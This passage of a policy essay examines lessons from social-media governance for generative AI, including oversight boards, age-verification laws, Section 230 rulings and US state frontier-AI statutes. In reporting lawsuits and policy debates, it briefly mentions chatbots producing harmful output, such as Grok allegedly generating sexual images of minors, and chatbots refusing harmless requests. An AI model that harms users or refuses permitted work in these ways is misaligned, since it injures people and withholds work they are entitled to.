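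The Board has less influence when Meta doesn't consult it. Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without the Board's input, and a coalition of civil society groups responded by calling on the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board is funded through an irrevocable trust but still needs new money from Meta. It has also sought to work with AI companies, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Meta had not moved forward with this. The Board made its case to AI developers anyway that October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

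### What binding authority would add

Before joining the Board, Yoshino kept asking whether its decisions would be binding, because he feared becoming a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks the Board's recommendations have had more impact than its binding rulings. Many of the rulings corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would have recognised if anyone there had looked properly, while the recommendations dealt with why such mistakes happened.

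The Board's binding power mattered most when compliance could hurt Meta's business. The Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents. Meta complied, even though Board members thought Hun Sen might block Facebook in response. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's account, but that recommendation wasn't binding, and Meta declined.

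An AI company that copied this arrangement exactly would give up very little power. When a board restores a post, the person who wrote it gets the post back. But by the time a board ruled on a chatbot's answer, the user would have read it, and the model might respond differently to the next person. The ruling would matter only if it changed the filters, the training or the model behaviour document. Those are general rules, and Meta kept the final say over its general rules.

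An outside board with real authority over an AI company's rules would therefore need powers that go further than the Board's. This would carry more risk, because its mistakes would affect everyone who uses the model. The company might also have to allow answers for which a court later held it liable, since Carozza and Nossel report that most legal experts expect chatbots to lack the protection US law gives platforms for users' posts. If the board's order led to a harmful answer, the board and the company could blame each other, whereas OpenAI's statement that it remains responsible at least makes it clear whom to blame.

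Companies can hand over authority more easily when the question is yes or no. A four-person panel at OpenAI, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of new AI systems, as O'Brien (2025) reported. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed a majority of the company's directors, though Yoshino and Lemos complain that its governing agreement is secret and that shareholders can override it. Both arrangements may restrain a company considerably, but neither lets the public see how a disputed rule about a model's answers was settled.

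A simpler reform would be to publish the advice and require the company to respond, as Yoshino and Lemos propose for recommendations. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it was going ahead with the erotic mode against the unanimous view of its own experts. Some advisers might speak less freely if their advice would be published, and a company might choose more agreeable ones. Still, much of Caplan's worry is about secrecy, which this reform would address while leaving the final decision with the company.

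Companies have little reason to set up outside oversight boards voluntarily. Klonick said that several platforms had considered boards like Meta's but decided their reputations were not suffering enough to need one. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis of their own before setting one up.

Outsiders can do some of the work uninvited. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about governments considered more democratic. The Board has no authority over four of those five companies, and it could publish the result without asking any of them.

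## Which lessons from social media regulation carry over to generative AI?

AI companies have little reason to give outsiders power over their rules, so governments may have to decide what to require of the companies. Governments faced the same decision about social media, and it depended partly on what kind of business a platform was. For years Google, Facebook and Twitter insisted they were technology companies, not media companies. Caplan and Philip Napoli, a media policy scholar at Duke, rejected that claim in *Why media companies insist they're not media companies* (Napoli and Caplan, 2017).

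### The technology company argument

The companies mainly argued that they did not make content. "We don't do our own content," said Google's Eric Schmidt. Steve Jobs cut short an interview with Esquire when the interviewer suggested that Apple was becoming a media company. Napoli and Caplan replied that distribution is as much a part of the media business as production. Cable and satellite television began by carrying other people's programmes, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated them anyway.

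Schmidt also said that Google was a technology company because three computer scientists ran it. By that standard, early radio would not have counted as media either, since it depended on the engineers of its day. Technology companies also argued that algorithms chose what users saw, without human editors. Napoli and Caplan answered that engineers make countless decisions when they design an algorithm, and that platforms face the same problems as editors whatever tools they use. Facebook, for example, censored a Norwegian journalist's post because it included the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, then reversed its decision after protests. Most platforms also depended on selling audiences to advertisers, as newspapers and broadcasters do.

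Investors valued technology companies more highly, so the label was worth money to platforms. It also kept them outside media law. US cable companies have had to carry public and educational programming and offer political candidates cheap advertising, and regulators review media mergers for their effect on the public interest as well as on competition. The label matters because US law regulates each communications technology separately. For example, the FCC had to reclassify internet providers as telecommunications services in 2015 before it could impose net neutrality, which stops them from favouring some traffic over other traffic.

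The replies show that a company can belong to the media business without making content or employing editors, but not that the old media rules would suit it. In the paper's conference version, *When Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies* (2016), Napoli and Caplan conceded that most of the traditional reasons for regulating broadcasters, such as their use of scarce public airwaves, don't necessarily apply to platforms. The 2017 article contains no regulatory recommendations.

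Neither version discusses generative AI, but a similar dispute has begun over it. The law professor Abiri (2024), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, objects to treating generative AI as a completely revolutionary technology. Governments that see it this way try to measure and reduce its risks. Abiri thinks this works well for dangers to national security or public health, but does little to build trust in something people use as a source of information.

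Courts often hear arguments over whether a chatbot is a product or a speaker. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a minor's conversations with a chatbot, concerned the system's design and operation, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, a defence that a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Platforms avoided comparison with publishers because publishers had duties, but an AI company may welcome the comparison when it brings a publisher's free speech rights. The label that suits a company can therefore change from case to case.

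### Passing a rule and making it work

A legislature can choose the right label and still write a rule that nobody knows how to carry out. Diktas and colleagues call this the *implementation gap* in the child safety article that Caplan co-wrote. They examined US bills that require or imply age checks and found that most give very little guidance on how to do them.

The bills fall into three groups. Laws that require identification for pornography sites passed mostly in Republican-led states. Children's privacy laws passed mostly in Democratic-led states, and although they don't always require age checks, they are hard for platforms to follow without knowing which users are children. States led by either party have also restricted social media for teenagers. Many of these laws require a parent's consent, so the platform must also check that the adult giving it is the parent.

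Bills that name a method usually offer government identification as one option. Diktas and colleagues cite a University of Maryland study that found nearly 29 million voting-age citizens had no current driver's licence and over 7 million had no other current government photo identification. Young people, racial minorities and people with lower incomes were more likely to lack it.

Several states also allow "commercially reasonable" methods of checking age, a phrase they barely define. The bills that allow these methods all forbid companies to keep the data afterwards. Diktas and colleagues think a child could get past a checker that keeps no data by using a parent's credit card or a fake ID, but that a check strong enough to prevent this would take away everyone's anonymity.

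The conflict is real, but they overstate it. A service can compare a live face with an identity card and then delete both images. A check that some teenagers evade may still stop others. Whether stopping them justifies the loss of anonymity that worried Caplan on the podcast is a political judgement that better technology won't settle.

Congress had tried age checks before. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors, but protected websites that checked ages, for example by credit card. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in 1997, partly because no effective way to check ages existed. In 2025, Diktas and colleagues still doubted that there was an effective way. But a month after their article appeared, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, so the constitutional obstacle is now smaller than they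 suggested.

New York's final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act turn a broad duty into concrete requirements, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn*. Elsewhere, companies still did not know in January 2026 which technologies regulators would approve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws*, and courts had blocked several age verification laws.

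Diktas and colleagues did not write about chatbots, and these laws fit chatbots badly. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from a New York University research centre, points out that legislators wrote the rules for platforms. A law against addictive feeds does nothing about a chatbot without a feed. But the implementation gap carries over easily. If a law tells AI companies to take "reasonable" care with teenagers, somebody has to decide how to test a chatbot's behaviour over a long conversation and how many failures to tolerate.

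### Two sets of recommendations

Other scholars have drawn explicit lessons for AI. In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (2025), Napoli and Adi list mistakes in governing social media that they think governments could repeat. One was to treat innovation as the guiding principle, which leads a government to ask which inventions a rule might prevent and makes it less likely to ask what harm will follow without the rule. Napoli and Caplan noted in 2016 that the FCC had congratulated itself for years on staying out of internet regulation. Napoli and Adi also stress the limits of self-regulation and call for a dedicated regulator.

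Appel (2025), in *Position*, makes four recommendations:

- counter bias and the perception of bias, for instance through transparency, oversight boards, researcher access and democratic input
- address specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and election integrity, and invest in trust and safety
- promote computational social science, which uses large datasets to study how people behave
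- take a more global perspective.

Both papers present social media as a warning, but their remedies can conflict. An oversight board that a company sets up voluntarily is a form of self-regulation. It could also make the model seem less biased without reducing the bias, which is close to Caplan's worry about consultation. Researcher access is a safer recommendation because it lets outsiders look for the bias themselves.

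A dedicated regulator could require such access and hire people who understand the evidence. It is hard to know whether one would have prevented the failures of social media, since the United States never created one for platforms. A regulator might also come to depend on the companies for expertise.

### Who wrote the answer?

When a chatbot defames somebody, the words come from the company's own system. This matters in US law because, under Section 230, a 1996 provision, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Platforms can therefore remove or rank users' posts without becoming liable for what remains. Napoli and Caplan pointed out that much of the content moderation platforms do is voluntary for this reason.

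Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI output. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks it does not, according to Reason. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who said that Character.AI had not raised the defence in a suit over its chatbot. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from the law's protection. A company could still argue that the user supplied the harmful part, for example by pasting in a false accusation and asking the chatbot to repeat it.

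Two rulings on March 24, 2026 show that Section 230 protection can depend on whether a platform is accused of generating content or of spreading it. The law professor Goldman (2026) describes both in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The same California judge heard two suits over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused Meta the protection of Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claim.

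Meta also said in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had noticed anything suspicious. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Napoli and Caplan made much the same argument against platforms that pointed to their algorithms. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine can "know" something.

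*Bouck* is a weak precedent. As the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note, the judge assumed that the allegations were true and made no factual findings. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the investors' claims. Higher courts may take a long time to settle the matter. In August a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) criticised this decision for exposing large and small services to long, expensive lawsuits.

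A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI is a more direct test. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that its chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). On their account, xAI's system itself produced the images that harmed them.

If Section 230 does not cover such output, the common American debate over whether to reduce platforms' immunity carries over poorly, because AI companies would not have that immunity. Plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims, as the *Bouck* investors discovered. But AI companies would have a stronger reason than platforms to block anything risky, and users already complain that chatbots block harmless requests.

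### Private conversations and downloaded models

Since other users rarely see a chatbot's answers, a dangerous conversation may go unnoticed unless the company looks for it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State litigation, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. But the company's systems process every message, and a legislature could require the company to scan those messages for signs of violence. That would mean monitoring everyone who uses a chatbot to talk about anger or despair.

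Private messaging may be a better guide to generative AI than public feeds. The scams in two related suits against Meta began with public advertisements, but the pressure on victims came in WhatsApp groups. Researchers can test chatbots from outside, as the Oversight Board did, but they can't see how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager over six months unless the teenager or the company shares the conversations.

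Rules borrowed from platforms are harder to apply to downloadable models. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer cannot suspend that person's account, check their age or recall the copy. The developer can decide what to train the model on and whether to release it, but users can train their copies further and undo some of its choices.

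In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) distinguishes developers, who build general models, from deployers, who turn them into products. Rules about appeals or age checks can still bind a deployer that offers a downloaded model to the public, but they have little effect on someone who runs the model at home.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, recommend open models under users' own control as an alternative to the large companies. They also want people to be able to move their personal data between AI services, because people found it hard to leave social networks where they had built followings.

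### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

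These laws mainly address severe risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to stop eating is far below that threshold, and so is one that refuses to write a horror story. Companies handle such cases every day under their usage policies, and they can comply with SB 53 without explaining how they decide them. Abiri's criticism applies to SB 53 because it regulates AI much more as a dangerous technology than as a medium. California covers some everyday harms in a separate law, SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

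SB 53 leaves much of its implementation to the companies. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking its commitments. This avoids having legislators prescribe a test that doesn't work, but it also rewards vague promises. Illinois's auditors should be able to check whether a company did what it said, though they may find it harder to object that it promised too little.

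### The case for waiting

Some critics would not want these laws to go further yet. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) warns that one-off regulation may distract, fail or backfire, and argues for rules that governments keep adjusting. One example from social media is NetzDG, a German law against illegal online speech, which Vykhrest calls excessively blunt. SB 53 could also become outdated, because it identifies the most advanced models by the amount of computing used to train them, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less.

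Regulation can also protect large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. New York's revenue threshold reduces this problem by exempting small developers. Age checks are more worrying if they apply to every chatbot, because a small company would need a reliable system before it had many customers.

But waiting can also protect large firms. Napoli and Caplan argued that platforms became dominant partly by avoiding media rules that might have slowed their growth. Platforms that later admitted to being some kind of media company had already benefited from denying it. In their 2016 paper, Napoli and Caplan acknowledged that early rules might discourage innovation, but warned that regulators who wait may be unable to "put the horse back in the barn".

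The risk of acting early depends on the rule. If mandatory incident reports turn out to be useless, a legislature can repeal the requirement, and companies will have lost some time on paperwork. A law that made every adult show identification to use a chatbot would be much harder to undo, because repealing it would not recover any data that had leaked.
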